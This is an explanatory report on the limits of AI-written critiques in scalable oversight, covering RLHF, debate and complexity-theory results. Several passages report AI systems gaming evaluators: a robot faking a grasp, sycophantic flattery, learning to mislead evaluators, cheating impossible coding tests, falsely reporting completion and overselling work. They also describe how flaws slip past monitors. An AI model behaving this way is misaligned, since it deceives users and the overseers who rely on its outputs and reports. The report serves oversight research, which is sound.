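# The verifiable-flaw ceiling: AI critiques and errors that people cannot confirm

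## How written critiques help people supervise AI

Developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, partly on human judgements of their output. Those judgements get less reliable as the work gets harder, because a person reviewing a thousand lines of code or a long scientific argument will miss things. One proposed remedy is to have a second AI model write critiques, which are claims that the output has a particular flaw, with whatever support the model can give. A person then decides whether each claim is right.

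Critiques may have an inherent limit. People can act only on flaws that they recognise as real once someone points them out, so critiques might remove the errors people can check and leave the deeper ones. Researchers often raise this worry but have no settled name for it. "The verifiable-flaw ceiling", or "the ceiling" for short, is this report's term for the limit that critique-based oversight reaches if it can remove only checkable flaws.

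### From human judgements to a training signal

The standard way to train a model on human opinion is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In reinforcement learning, the model tries something and receives a score, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A video game has a built-in score, but nobody can write down a rule for scoring how helpful an answer is, so RLHF learns one from people's feedback.

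The modern version goes back to Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, who worked with simulated robots and Atari games. A person watched two clips of behaviour, each a second or two long, and picked the better one. A separate neural network, the reward model, learned to predict those picks. It gives each clip a score $r$, and turns two scores into a probability that the person prefers the first clip:

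$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1} + e^{r_2}}$$

Equal scores predict an even chance that the person will choose either option, and a lead of 2 predicts about an 88% chance that they will choose the higher-scoring one. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the person's actual choices. The system learning the task then practises against the reward model, which can score attempts indefinitely. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 such comparisons, which took less than an hour of one person's time. The person only had to be able to recognise a backflip.

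With language models, people compare or rate written answers instead of clips. Where a program can check the result against unit tests or a known answer, developers now sometimes use that check as the reward, with no human feedback. No such check exists for what Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, call "fuzzy" tasks, such as diplomacy, moral philosophy or research on AI safety. RLHF is also still used as one stage among several, as in *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe that places it after training on example answers and training on checkable results. The survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) includes a further variant, in which an AI model gives the feedback instead of a person.

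### When an output looks better than it is

RLHF rewards the outputs that evaluators approve of, which are the ones that look right to them. Training outputs to look right usually also makes them right, but when the two goals conflict, RLHF favors outputs that look right.

In an early case, OpenAI trained a robot to grasp an object while people judged its attempts from video. The robot learned to hold its hand between the camera and the object so that it only seemed to be grasping it. The researchers fixed this by drawing thick white lines in the scene, which gave the evaluators a reference for judging depth.

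A much larger case reached the public in April 2025, when an update made ChatGPT noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which probably contributed to the problem. The new version did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and trial users liked it. A few expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway and began withdrawing it three days later.

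Controlled evidence is scarcer, and the best-known study is disputed. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had people judge a model's answers before and after RLHF. Evaluators had three minutes for reading-comprehension questions and ten for programming problems, where they could run the code. After RLHF, approval rose by 14.3 percentage points on programming and by 6 to 9 points on reading, while correctness barely changed. Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll examined the code and point out in ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that the reward model for the reading task never saw the story. The model in training saw so little of it that in about 86 to 88% of cases it could not have worked out the answer, which left it little to learn except persuasion. When they re-ran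 one setting with the full stories, a newer model and different prompts, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, with no sign of the misleading behaviour. Wen and colleagues had told them that the limited information was deliberate, since real evaluators also lack the time to read everything.

The re-run included no human evaluators and did not cover the programming task, where cut-off text was a milder problem. It therefore does not settle how large the effect is in ordinary RLHF, but it does make the original numbers a poor guide to its size. Both sides accept that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead.

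### One round of critique

OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) observes that people struggle to spot every bug in a large program or every factual error in a long essay. A model trained on their approval may therefore learn to make errors they consistently overlook. A second model that points out those errors would make people more likely to notice them.

The method has three roles. The policy is the AI model whose outputs are being judged. The critic is the AI model that writes objections to those outputs. The evaluator, a person or a model standing in for one, decides whether an output is acceptable. The policy and critic can be the same network. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained one model to do both jobs so that any information the policy encodes about its own mistakes would also be available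 to the critic.

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example of a round of critique. A user wants a Python function that makes a list containing *n* empty lists.

1. The policy answers with this code:

```python
def n_lists(n):
    return [[]] * n
```

2. The critic reads the request and the answer, quotes the second line, and objects that it creates *n* references to a single list, so that a change to one changes them all.
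3. The evaluator checks the objection and accepts or rejects it.
4. The verdict on the answer follows. An accepted objection this serious earns the code a low rating. Had the evaluator rejected it and found nothing else wrong, the code would have passed.
5. Both models learn from the outcome. The low rating makes the policy less likely to write such code again, and the evaluator's acceptance makes the critic more likely to write objections of that sort.

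In the example above, a contractor had deliberately put the bug into a working answer. Most actual experiments run only part of the loop. Saunders and colleagues taught their model to imitate critiques written by people. McAleese and colleagues applied RLHF to the critic itself. Contractors scored several critiques of the same code from 1 to 7 on a number of points, including whether each critique left out a serious problem and whether it alleged one that did not exist. A reward model learned to predict these scores, and the critic trained against that reward model. *Critique-RL* (2025) keeps the policy fixed and trains only the critic. In that set-up, the critic's comments became more helpful, but its ability to tell good answers from bad ones lagged, sometimes so far that training collapsed. *Critique-RL* therefore trains the two skills in separate stages.

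The evaluator's limits enter the system at step 5, where the critic's reward depends on what the evaluator accepts. Deciding whether to accept an objection is a human judgement, open to the same weaknesses as judging the original answer. The method helps only if the objection is easier to judge than the answer.

### Finding a flaw and confirming it

Saunders and colleagues make this their key assumption, with the example that "verifying a bug in code is easier than finding bugs". The list function fits that example. A quick test doesn't reveal its bug, because `n_lists(3)` displays `[[], [], []]`, just as a correct version would. The bug shows only when another part of the program puts an item into one of the lists. In a calendar built on this function, an appointment on Monday would appear on every day of the week, and anyone looking for the cause would probably start with the code that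 handles appointments. Unless they already knew about this kind of bug, they would have little reason to suspect the line that causes it.

Once the critic has quoted that line, two more settle the matter:

```python
a = n_lists(3)
a[0].append("x")    # a is now [['x'], ['x'], ['x']]
```

This takes seconds. For comparison, the contractors whom McAleese and colleagues hired to review code had a median of five years' experience with Python and took a median of about fifty minutes per example to write their critiques. That figure covers a whole review, so it overstates the time spent on any single bug, but without a critic the evaluator would have to do the whole review.

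*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) assumes that for many tasks people can evaluate a result more easily than they could produce it. RLHF as a whole relies on this assumption. But the paper acknowledges that when the output is only a yes or no, checking it can be as much work as answering the question, though checking becomes easier again if the model has to explain its answer. Critiques rely on a narrower assumption, that a person can judge one specific objection more easily than they can search the entire output for faults. This can hold even where the broader assumption fails. For example, someone who could never confirm that a large program is correct may still be able to tell whether line 40 divides by zero.

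There is also the critic's side of the bargain. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe an automated reviewer that OpenAI runs on its own code and that was handling more than 100,000 outside code submissions a day by October 2025. They find that the reviewer catches a large share of known serious bugs on a small fraction of the computation that writing the code took. This makes critics affordable, but the cost that matters for the ceiling is the one that falls on the human reader, and Trębacz and colleagues count it separately. Let $p$ be the chance that a finding is right, $S$ the cost it saves if it is, $V$ the cost of having a person check it, and $F$ the harm done by a false alarm. The finding is worth showing to a programmer when

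$$pS - V - (1 - p)F > 0$$

In an invented example, a finding has an 80% chance of being right, would save an hour if it is right, and would cause an extra five minutes of annoyance if it is wrong. If checking it takes ten minutes, the expected gain is 48 − 10 − 1, or 37 minutes. If checking takes an hour, the expected loss is 13 minutes, so a reviewer tuned by this formula would leave the finding out even though it is probably correct.

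### A place among other methods

Critiques are part of scalable oversight, the search for ways to supervise models on tasks that people find hard or impossible to evaluate. Leike and colleagues proposed a general scheme called recursive reward modeling, in which people train an assistant on a task they can evaluate unaided, use it to help them evaluate a harder task, and repeat. To train a model that writes fantasy novels, for instance, a user would have assistants summarise the plot, follow the characters' development and check the grammar instead of reading every draft in full. Each of these tasks is easier to evaluate than the book. A critic is one such assistant. Debate is a related method in which two models argue opposing sides before a weaker judge. Leike and colleagues left open whether an assistant's mistakes would grow or shrink as the process repeats.

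### What makes a flaw confirmable

A confirmable flaw is one that a given evaluator, with given time and tools, can correctly recognise as real once a critique points it out. The definition doesn't cover how serious the flaw is or how hard it was to find. Confirmability is always relative to the evaluator, because one person may be able to confirm a bug that another can't.

In another example from McAleese and colleagues, a program should open files only inside a folder named `/safedir`, and it enforces this by testing whether a file's full path begins with those characters. The critic writes that an attacker could get around the test with a similarly named folder or with a symlink, a file that silently redirects to another location. Most programmers can confirm the first flaw immediately, since `/safedir_old` also begins with `/safedir`. The second depends on whether a certain Python function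 follows symlinks when it works out the full path. A programmer who knows that it doesn't will agree at once, and one who doesn't know can look it up or test it on a computer. Without a manual or a computer, the programmer who doesn't know can only trust the critique. A reader who has never programmed may be unable to confirm either flaw.

Whether people can confirm a flaw also depends on how much time they have. Wen and colleagues gave evaluators three minutes with a passage of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), whereas the people who established the correct answers had no time limit. Only the second group might well be able to confirm an objection that required comparing two distant scenes. Tools can also help, as the white lines in the robot video did by letting evaluators see a failure they otherwise could not.

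Because the definition includes the word "correctly", an evaluator can't pass simply by agreeing with every objection. Such an evaluator would agree with all the true objections without having confirmed any of them.

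## The case that critiques stop helping when people cannot confirm them

Imagine a perfect critic. It notices every flaw in every output and describes each one clearly and honestly. An evaluator still has to decide which objections to accept, and some of them will concern flaws that this evaluator cannot confirm. The argument for a ceiling starts there:

1. The evaluator rejects an output only after accepting a critique of it.
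2. The evaluator accepts a critique only after confirming that the flaw is real.
3. Some outputs have serious flaws, none of which this evaluator can confirm.
4. Therefore some seriously flawed outputs pass, however good the critic is.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so rejecting it means rejecting at least one of them. Premise 1 is false if the evaluator also rejects work that nobody can check. Premise 2 is false if the evaluator takes the critic's word, as real evaluators may well do. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues reanalysed earlier work that seemed to show benefits from a simple oversight method. They suggest that people answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest, a strategy that provides no meaningful oversight as models become more capable. Premise 3 is an empirical claim, and most of the disagreement is about how often it holds for work that matters.

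Saunders and colleagues list what several training methods reward a model for doing. Their entry for a short form of debate, in which one model answers and another criticises the answer, is "give outputs without critiques that humans judge as valid". An output can meet that standard either by being flawless or by having only flaws that nobody can confirm.

### How a deep flaw survives

In the simpler case, the critic raises the flaw and the evaluator does not accept it. Jan Leike, who has worked on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) at OpenAI and Anthropic, discusses a hypothetical example in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022). An AI system predicts biological processes in great detail but struggles to explain its predictions, and it uses them to design a drug. People can test the drug in trials, but these would miss side effects that take a very long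 time to appear. Now suppose a critic with the same predictive ability objects that the drug damages the liver after twenty years. The critic may be right, but the trial data look fine and the evaluator has no way to check the objection.

The flaw can also survive because the critic never mentions it. Suppose a critic earns 1 point when the evaluator accepts an objection, loses $f$ points when the evaluator rejects one, and gets nothing for staying silent. If the evaluator accepts a given objection with probability $a$, raising it earns on average

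$$a - (1 - a)f$$

With $f = 1$, an objection is worth raising only if the evaluator is more likely than not to accept it. A critic that is 95% sure of a deep flaw, but has a 20% chance of convincing the evaluator, loses 0.6 points on average by mentioning it. A complaint about a missing input check, with a 90% chance of acceptance, gains 0.8 on average. The critic's own confidence in the flaw doesn't appear in the formula. This training makes the deep objection rarer even if nobody wants that and the critic has no motive to hide anything. Dropping the penalty helps only partly. If the evaluator has time for just one objection per output, the critic still scores highest by raising the most convincing one.

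OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) describes how McAleese and colleagues trained a model to critique code. The contractor who compared the critiques had also planted a bug in the code, so the critic did not have to persuade the contractor that this bug was real, though it did have to persuade them of any other flaw. On naturally occurring bugs, contractors preferred the new critic's comments to ChatGPT's in 63% of cases, partly because it made fewer petty complaints and invented fewer problems. OpenAI wanted that result, but an evaluator who can't tell real problems from invented ones will discourage critics from reporting either.

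Confirmation is the last of three steps, and the process can fail at any of them. The critic first has to detect the flaw. It may be unable to do so in an obfuscated argument, which is a long argument for a false conclusion in which neither side can locate the faulty step. The critic then has to put the flaw into words, which is a separate skill. Saunders and colleagues point out that people can tell cats from dogs at a glance but may be unable to explain why a certain cat photo is not a dog. Their summarising model might have recognised a particular worker's writing style and guessed that the summary was poor without knowing what was wrong with it. The discriminator-critique gap, which compares how well a model recognises flawed outputs with how well it names flaws that people accept, partly reflects failures at this second step. Finally, the evaluator has to confirm the flaw.

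If the critic detects 90% of flaws and can explain 80% of those, and the evaluator can confirm half of what the critic explains, the process catches 36% of all flaws. A critic that detected and explained every flaw would raise this to 50%. Going higher would require a better-equipped evaluator, or a critic that finds easier ways to demonstrate the same flaws. The ceiling concerns only the third step, confirmation, but the critic's incentive makes it harder to tell which step failed. A critic that has learned not to mention flaws the evaluator wouldn't accept looks as if it couldn't explain them.

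### A thousand outputs

In a hypothetical example, a policy produces 1,000 outputs, of which 600 are sound, 300 have confirmable flaws and 100 have only unconfirmable flaws. In a perfect round of critique, the critic raises every flaw, and the evaluator rejects the 300 outputs with confirmable flaws and accepts the other 700. The flawed share falls from 40% of all outputs to 14.3% of accepted ones (100 in 700). A second round would reject nothing, because every remaining flaw is unconfirmable.

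Suppose the developer then trains the policy to imitate the 700 accepted outputs. The next 1,000 outputs will contain about 857 sound ones and 143 with unconfirmable flaws. There are far fewer flawed outputs overall than at the start, but more with unconfirmable flaws, because these make up a larger share of the outputs once the rejected ones are removed.

If evaluators like both kinds of accepted output equally, the share stays at 14.3%. Suppose instead that the flawed ones look slightly better, so that each further round of training doubles their number relative to the sound ones:

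| Outputs per 1,000 | Sound | Confirmable flaws | Unconfirmable flaws | Flawed share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original policy | 600 | 300 | 100 | 40% |
| After imitating accepted outputs | 857 | 0 | 143 | 14.3% |
| One further round | 750 | 0 | 250 | 25% |
| Two further rounds | 600 | 0 | 400 | 40% |
| Three further rounds | 429 | 0 | 571 | 57.1% |

After two more rounds, the policy makes as many errors as it did originally. The evaluator has rejected nothing since the first round, and average ratings have risen each time, so this would look like steady improvement to the developer.

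The result depends heavily on the assumption that the flawed outputs look better. If they looked slightly worse, so that each round halved their number relative to the sound ones, two further rounds would cut the flawed share to 4%. One reason to expect them to look better is that a model that overstates its results can leave out bad news that an accurate report would have to include. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* reports that AI systems often oversell their work, play down problems and claim to have finished when they have not, mostly on larger and more difficult tasks.

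### Versions of the worry

The general worry about human feedback, with or without critiques, is that it may reward work that only looks good. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) lists critics among the remedies. The narrower worry is that critics have the same problem.

Saunders and colleagues came close to stating the ceiling in 2022, when they listed the limitations of their work. They write that their approach cannot reveal problems that the critic model cannot put into words, which may be a core difficulty of alignment. They also doubt that every hard task has an assistance task that is easier to evaluate. For example, asking how to solve climate change may raise complex economic questions, and answering those may require predicting the effects of climate change, so splitting up the problem can lead a person back to where they started.

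An appendix labeled "highly speculative" describes how training could make the problem worse. Suppose a model can produce some good outputs but can't always explain why a worse output is worse. Then nothing in its training discourages the worse output, and training it to avoid criticism eventually produces work that only looks good. The recommended fix is to improve the critic until it can explain flaws at least as well as the policy can produce good work.

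The same appendix has an example that favours critiques, a hypothetical security vulnerability that is common but that no human has discovered. A model trained on people's labels of programs as safe or vulnerable would not learn to avoid this vulnerability, because the labels would be wrong. A critic might still report it. A model that has learned which critiques people find helpful could predict that people would be able to verify this one, even though nobody has seen a critique like it.

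So people may be able to confirm far more than they already know, once someone shows it to them. Saunders and colleagues note that their critic, which only imitated human critiques, was unlikely to write one that no human worker would have written. Rewarding a critic when people accept its objections has the advantage of giving it a reason to go further, as long as people can follow it. Saunders and colleagues add that there may be vulnerabilities that a model cannot explain to anyone.

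OpenAI wrote in 2024 that if a task or response is extremely complex, even an expert with a model's help may be unable to evaluate it correctly. It also noted that its critic had worked on fairly short answers and on errors confined to a single place, whereas real mistakes are sometimes spread across many parts of an answer. A spread-out error might be hard to confirm even if no part of it is hard to understand.

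Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, is concerned mainly with what Carlsmith calls conceptual research, such as philosophy, futurism and some political debate. Scientists can often test a claim by experiment, and mathematicians can check a proof, but in conceptual research people can only think about a claim and argue over it, and they never get to see the answer. Carlsmith considers humanity's record at evaluating such work fairly weak. Some alignment research is conceptual, including overall strategies and arguments that a system is safe. As an extreme case, Carlsmith imagines a giant team of crowd workers trying to evaluate new research in string theory. Splitting the task into small pieces and having AI systems debate the relevant points in front of them probably wouldn't help them much, and string theorists might have the same trouble evaluating superhuman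 string theory. But Carlsmith thinks it would be substantially easier to evaluate AI research at the level of the best human experts, and is reasonably optimistic about work that experiments can test.

The most detailed of these accounts is *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) from the UK's AI Security Institute. They consider a plan in which AI agents do a growing share of alignment research, including the research that developers use to judge whether the next model is safe. They call a task fuzzy if it has no clear evaluation criteria. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise, such as judging whether a picture contains a bus. They call a fuzzy task hard to supervise if human judgement of it is also systematically flawed. Their main examples are deciding how much an experiment on a test model reveals about a real one, and combining many pieces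 of evidence into one estimate of risk.

Systematic mistakes matter because they don't cancel out when many people judge the same thing, as random mistakes tend to. Bowkis and colleagues recall that nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in the aether, a medium that supposedly carried light waves, until Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. A physicist in 1880 who read the objection that there is no aether would probably have rejected it with confidence. An evaluator whose judgement is systematically wrong in this way has no reason to ask for more time or help, whereas one who can't confirm a flaw may at least know that they can't, and could ask.

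Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons why errors in AI research may be harder for people to spot than errors in human research. Critiques would help with some of these problems much more than others. AI systems may make mistakes that no human would, such as naming the file for a test of hidden misbehaviour `scheming_test.py`, which could reveal to the model that it is being tested. Reviewers might not think to check the file name, but they would see the problem once a critic pointed it out. Training on human approval is a more serious problem, because if reviewers have a critic, the errors that remain should be those they miss even with its help. And if the research depends on concepts or rules of thumb that people cannot follow, they may be unable to identify its errors at all.

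A body of research can also mislead even if no single paper is wrong. In one example from Bowkis and colleagues, ten papers each give evidence that a new model is not scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden objective), but all ten may rely on the same theory of how such models behave. A critic could point this out, and the evaluator could confirm it by reading the papers. The evaluator would still have to decide how much it weakens the case, which is another judgement that is hard to supervise. In most sciences, later experiments eventually expose mistakes like this. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment can't count on that, because the later experiment might be the release of a dangerous model.

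Bowkis and colleagues cite results from April 2026 in which Claude Opus 4.7, when given impossible coding tasks, tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing such tasks in 29% of samples. Together with Redwood Research's observations, these figures support the claim that models learn to make their work look better than it is. The figures can't measure how many flaws people cannot confirm, because they include only flaws that someone confirmed. Bowkis and colleagues also say that many current errors are relatively easy to catch.

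### The optimists' reply

In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* (2023), Leike accepts that there is a limit but argues that it is high enough. In recursive reward modeling, as Leike describes it, people can evaluate level-one tasks unaided and level-two tasks, such as writing a large program, with an assistant trained on level one. Leike says that with this kind of help, people could obtain all the alignment research that has no flaws they could confirm if someone pointed them out. This limit is nearly the same as the verifiable-flaw ceiling, and Leike thinks reaching it "would get us very far".

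The main support for this view is that evaluating work is usually easier than producing it. Leike's 2022 essay gives the example of NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. A paper takes perhaps a thousand hours to write, and four reviewers might spend twelve hours on it in total. Yet when two committees judged the same papers, they agreed on whether to accept them 77% of the time. Much of that agreement could be chance, since two committees that each accepted a quarter of papers at random would agree 62.5% of the time. The figure also measures agreement, not correctness, and reviewers who shared a blind spot would agree even when they were wrong. The essay's stronger figure, 94% agreement on accepting the papers rated highly enough for a talk or spotlight, also measures only agreement.

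Leike also argues that it would be odd if alignment research were no easier to evaluate than to produce. In that case, someone who solved alignment could not convince anyone else, and every developer would have to find the solution again. This shows that much depends on people being able to evaluate such research, but not that they can. Carlsmith adds that human researchers often have good evidence that a colleague is honestly trying to do good work, so they don't rely entirely on judging the work itself. They may not have such evidence about an AI system.

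The 2022 essay describes some exceptions. Buyers of nutritional supplements would need expensive laboratory equipment to check what is in them, so they go by how they feel, and poor products flood the market. Work designed to deceive may also be much harder to evaluate than ordinary work. For instance, someone who controls only the random numbers in a model's training can plant a hidden weakness in it, and a reviewer who doesn't know this is possible will miss it. A critic could explain the trick, which might make this particular flaw confirmable, but supplement buyers would still need laboratory equipment to confirm a critique.

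Leike's *Alignment is not solved* (2026) is more hopeful overall, though it reports little progress on hard fuzzy tasks after much of a year's research on them at Anthropic. Leike writes that people could still read and understand what models produced in January 2026, but that supervising models on tasks where people no longer can is an unsolved problem. Leike argues that developers need only build an AI researcher about as good as the best human ones, which could then work on this problem. Human experts could still follow its work because it is in their own field. Hard-to-supervise tasks complicate this plan, because Bowkis and colleagues believe that human experts already misjudge some alignment research.

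The reply succeeds only if unconfirmable flaws are rare in the work that matters and people recognise the tasks where they are not rare. In the 2023 talk, Leike says that knowing whether a particular alignment proposal is at level two is one of the core difficulties. Training must also not favour unconfirmable flaws, but a commenter in the forum discussion of *A minimal viable product for alignment*, an earlier proposal by Leike, objects that it would.

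Suppose that in the invented example, only 5 of the 1,000 outputs had unconfirmable flaws instead of 100, and 395 had confirmable ones. After the first round of critique, 0.8% of the remaining outputs would be flawed. But if each further round of training doubled the number of outputs with unconfirmable flaws relative to sound ones, the flawed outputs would make up more than half after seven rounds, compared with three in the original example. Leike's essay concedes that developers can over-optimise any measure of research quality, but maintains that some measures will stay useful for a while. How long they stay useful depends on how rare unconfirmable flaws are at first and how strongly evaluators prefer outputs that contain them.

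## What complexity theory says about checking a single objection

The share of flaws that people cannot confirm depends partly on how many flaws have a short demonstration. Complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much work problems require, has exact results about short demonstrations, and researchers have used them to think about AI oversight.

### A limited checker and a powerful prover

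In the 1980s, Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff introduced interactive proofs, in which a checker with limited computing power questions a prover that has unlimited computing power and may be lying. The question is which claims the checker can reliably settle. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) applied this idea to AI. It replaced the human judge with a fast algorithm and gave the AI models unlimited computing power, so that only the judge's limits restrict what the system can do.

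"Fast" here means polynomial time: the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. For an input of length 100, an algorithm that takes the square of the length needs 10,000 steps. One whose work doubles with each added symbol needs about $10^{30}$. Complexity theorists sort yes-or-no questions into classes:

- P contains the questions that a fast algorithm can answer unaided.
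- NP contains the questions for which every "yes" has a certificate, meaning a short piece of evidence that lets a fast algorithm confirm it.
- co-NP contains the questions for which every "no" has a certificate.
- The polynomial hierarchy contains questions that alternate "there is" and "for every" a fixed number of times before a fast check. P is level 0, and NP and co-NP make up level 1. A typical level 2 question asks whether there is an $x$ such that every $y$ passes the check.
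- PSPACE contains the questions that an algorithm can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes all the other classes.

In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, Lance Fortnow illustrates NP with a search for 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. Nobody knows a method much faster than trying every group of 300. But anyone given a list of 300 names can check it by looking up 44,850 pairs.

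Most complexity theorists believe that P and NP differ, but nobody has proved it. Anthropic's computer-checked proof of an algebraic counterpart in November 2026 did not settle the question, as Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains. If P and NP were equal, the whole hierarchy would collapse into P, and a fast evaluator could in principle find every flaw that falls within it without a critic.

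### A critique as a certificate

Let $x$ be the task, $a$ the policy's answer and $c$ a critique. The evaluator is a checker $V(x, a, c)$ that works within a time limit and outputs 1 to accept the critique or 0 to reject it. Assume for now that $V$ never accepts a false critique. A wrong answer is then caught only if there is some $c$ for which $V(x, a, c) = 1$. A perfect critic finds that $c$ whenever it exists, so the answers that survive are those for which

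$$\forall c \;\; V(x, a, c) = 0$$

Every right answer survives, because $V$ accepts no false critiques. A wrong answer also survives if it has no certificate that $V$ accepts, and these wrong answers make up the ceiling.

Now suppose that training rewards the policy for answers that survive. The policy moves first and may choose any answer, which gives "there is an $a$". The critic sees that answer and may choose any critique, which gives "for every $c$". The evaluator then runs the check. The policy therefore succeeds if

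$$\exists a \; \forall c \;\; V(x, a, c) = 0$$

This is a level 2 question. Without the critic, the evaluator would have to judge the answer directly, and the formula would shrink to "there is an $a$ that the evaluator approves", which is level 1. Saunders and colleagues point out that the standard example of a hardest problem at level 2 is essentially a request for an answer with no recognisable critique. That is why they consider critiques a particularly natural kind of help. An appendix to their paper matches five training methods to levels of the hierarchy:

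| Training method | What people provide | What the policy learns to do | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | Example answers | Imitate people's answers | 0 |
| RLHF | Evaluations of answers | Give answers in which people find no flaws | 1 |
| Two-step debate | Judgements of critiques | Give answers that attract no critique people accept | 2 |
| Two-step recursive reward modeling | Judgements of critiques, and evaluations of answers made with a critic's help | Give answers in which people find no flaws even with a critic's help | 2 |
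| Iterative refinement | Improved versions of answers | Give answers that people cannot improve | 0 |

Iterative refinement is at level 0 because people have to write the better answer themselves, and it isn't clear that this improves on what they could do alone. Reaching level 3 would require another model that criticises the critiques, with people judging its criticism.

A higher level doesn't guarantee better results. Saunders and colleagues paired honest summaries with deliberately misleading ones and compared two automatic ways of picking the honest one. The first used a model's direct estimate of whether each summary had flaws (level 1). The second had the model write several critiques of each summary and used the highest predicted helpfulness among them (level 2). Generating more critiques improved the second method, but it levelled off below the first. The model that scored the critiques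 may have favoured petty ones. Also, the errors in the human labels behind the direct estimate were probably careless rather than systematic, and careless errors tend to cancel out. The theory predicts that critiques help when people can't judge the answer itself, which this experiment didn't really test.

### Three wrong answers

Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) describes 3-SAT as the prototypical hard problem in NP. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses. Each clause names three conditions, at least one of which must hold, and the task is to find true-or-false values that satisfy every clause at once. For example:

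$$(p \lor q \lor \lnot r) \land (\lnot p \lor r \lor s) \land (\lnot q \lor \lnot r \lor \lnot s)$$

Suppose the policy answers that $p$ is true and the rest are false. The critic names the second clause, which needs $p$ to be false, $r$ to be true or $s$ to be true. The evaluator looks up the three values and finds that none of these holds. The check would still take three lookups if the formula had a million clauses. Every failed assignment breaks at least one clause, so every wrong answer of this kind has a certificate and there is no ceiling. A patient evaluator could also have checked every clause alone, so the critic saves a great deal of work here but doesn't expose any error the evaluator couldn't have found.

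Now suppose the policy only has to say whether a formula is satisfiable. If it wrongly answers "unsatisfiable", the critic can refute it with one satisfying assignment. Finding that assignment might take an enormous search, but checking it takes one pass through the formula. If the policy wrongly answers "satisfiable", the critic has to show that every assignment fails, and 100 variables have about $10^{30}$ assignments. Some formulas contain a small contradictory part that the critic can quote, but no known method gives a short refutation for every unsatisfiable formula. If short refutations always existed, NP would equal co-NP, which most complexity theorists doubt.

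This asymmetry affects what the policy learns. On formulas without a short refutation, critiques never catch a wrong "satisfiable" but always catch a wrong "unsatisfiable". A policy rewarded only for surviving critiques should therefore always answer "satisfiable" on these formulas. The evaluator could reject that answer unless it comes with a satisfying assignment, but this works only where right answers have certificates.

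In practice, the asymmetry sometimes favours the critic. The claim that a program never crashes resembles the claim that a formula is unsatisfiable, because a single counterexample, in this case an input that crashes the program, refutes it. Critics are well placed to challenge such sweeping claims, provided the evaluator can run the program.

Better algorithms can shorten refutations. In October 2026, OpenAI published a method that solves 3-SAT faster than a widely used conjecture had allowed. The record of its run on an unsatisfiable formula is itself a refutation, since a checker could follow it line by line. But for $n$ variables the running time is roughly

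$$2^{O(n \log\log n / \sqrt{\log n})}$$

The exponent grows only slightly more slowly than $n$, so the record is still far too long for a fast checker.

The length of a refutation also depends on what kinds of reasoning the checker accepts. Anyone who can count can see that eleven pigeons can't each have their own hole if there are only ten. In some weak systems of logic, the shortest proof of this principle grows exponentially with the number of pigeons, as Go Check Yourself's *Complexity theory and proof complexity* (2026) notes. A flaw may therefore have a very short certificate for an evaluator who knows the right idea, even if it has no short certificate for another evaluator.

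For the last case, suppose the policy is asked about a position in a board game with a limit on the number of moves, and it wrongly answers that White can force a win. The critic might point to Black's best reply, but the evaluator then has to decide who is winning in the new position. To refute the answer, the critic needs a strategy with a reply to every move White might make on every turn. If White has ten options on each of ten turns, that means ten billion lines of play. A short demonstration exists only in special positions, such as those where Black can force a quick win.

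More rounds can help when a single critique isn't enough. Irving and colleagues suggest having the two sides play the game out, since even a novice can count the score at the end. The right verdict depends on the entire tree of possible games, but if both players are perfect, the result of one game reveals it. Irving and colleagues show that with perfect play and a polynomial number of rounds, debate can answer any question in PSPACE.

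Their example of counting primes shows how this works without a board. Suppose the policy misstates how many primes there are below a billion. The critic asks for separate counts for the lower and upper halves of the range. If these add up to the false total, at least one is wrong, and the critic says which. The policy then has to split that half in the same way. After about thirty rounds, the dispute is over whether a single number is prime, which the judge can check. Experiments are needed to find out whether people can judge such exchanges on less clear-cut subjects.

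### When the policy shows its working

A single critique can be enough to expose an error in a long calculation if the policy has to write out its steps. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) study a procedure called cross-examination in *Debate is efficient with your time*. One model records every intermediate result, and the other points to one step that does not follow from the steps before it. If the final result is wrong, at least one step must be wrong, so the location of that step serves as the certificate of the error.

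For a calculation made of $s$ simple logical operations, the judge needs to read at most

$$\log_2 s + 3$$

bits. The logarithm covers the location of the disputed operation, and the other three bits are its claimed output and its two inputs. A calculation with a million operations would require about 23 bits. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also prove that a similarly small amount of reading is enough for essentially everything that an efficient debate can decide. After the debate, one side writes out the judge's own calculation and the other side looks for an error in it.

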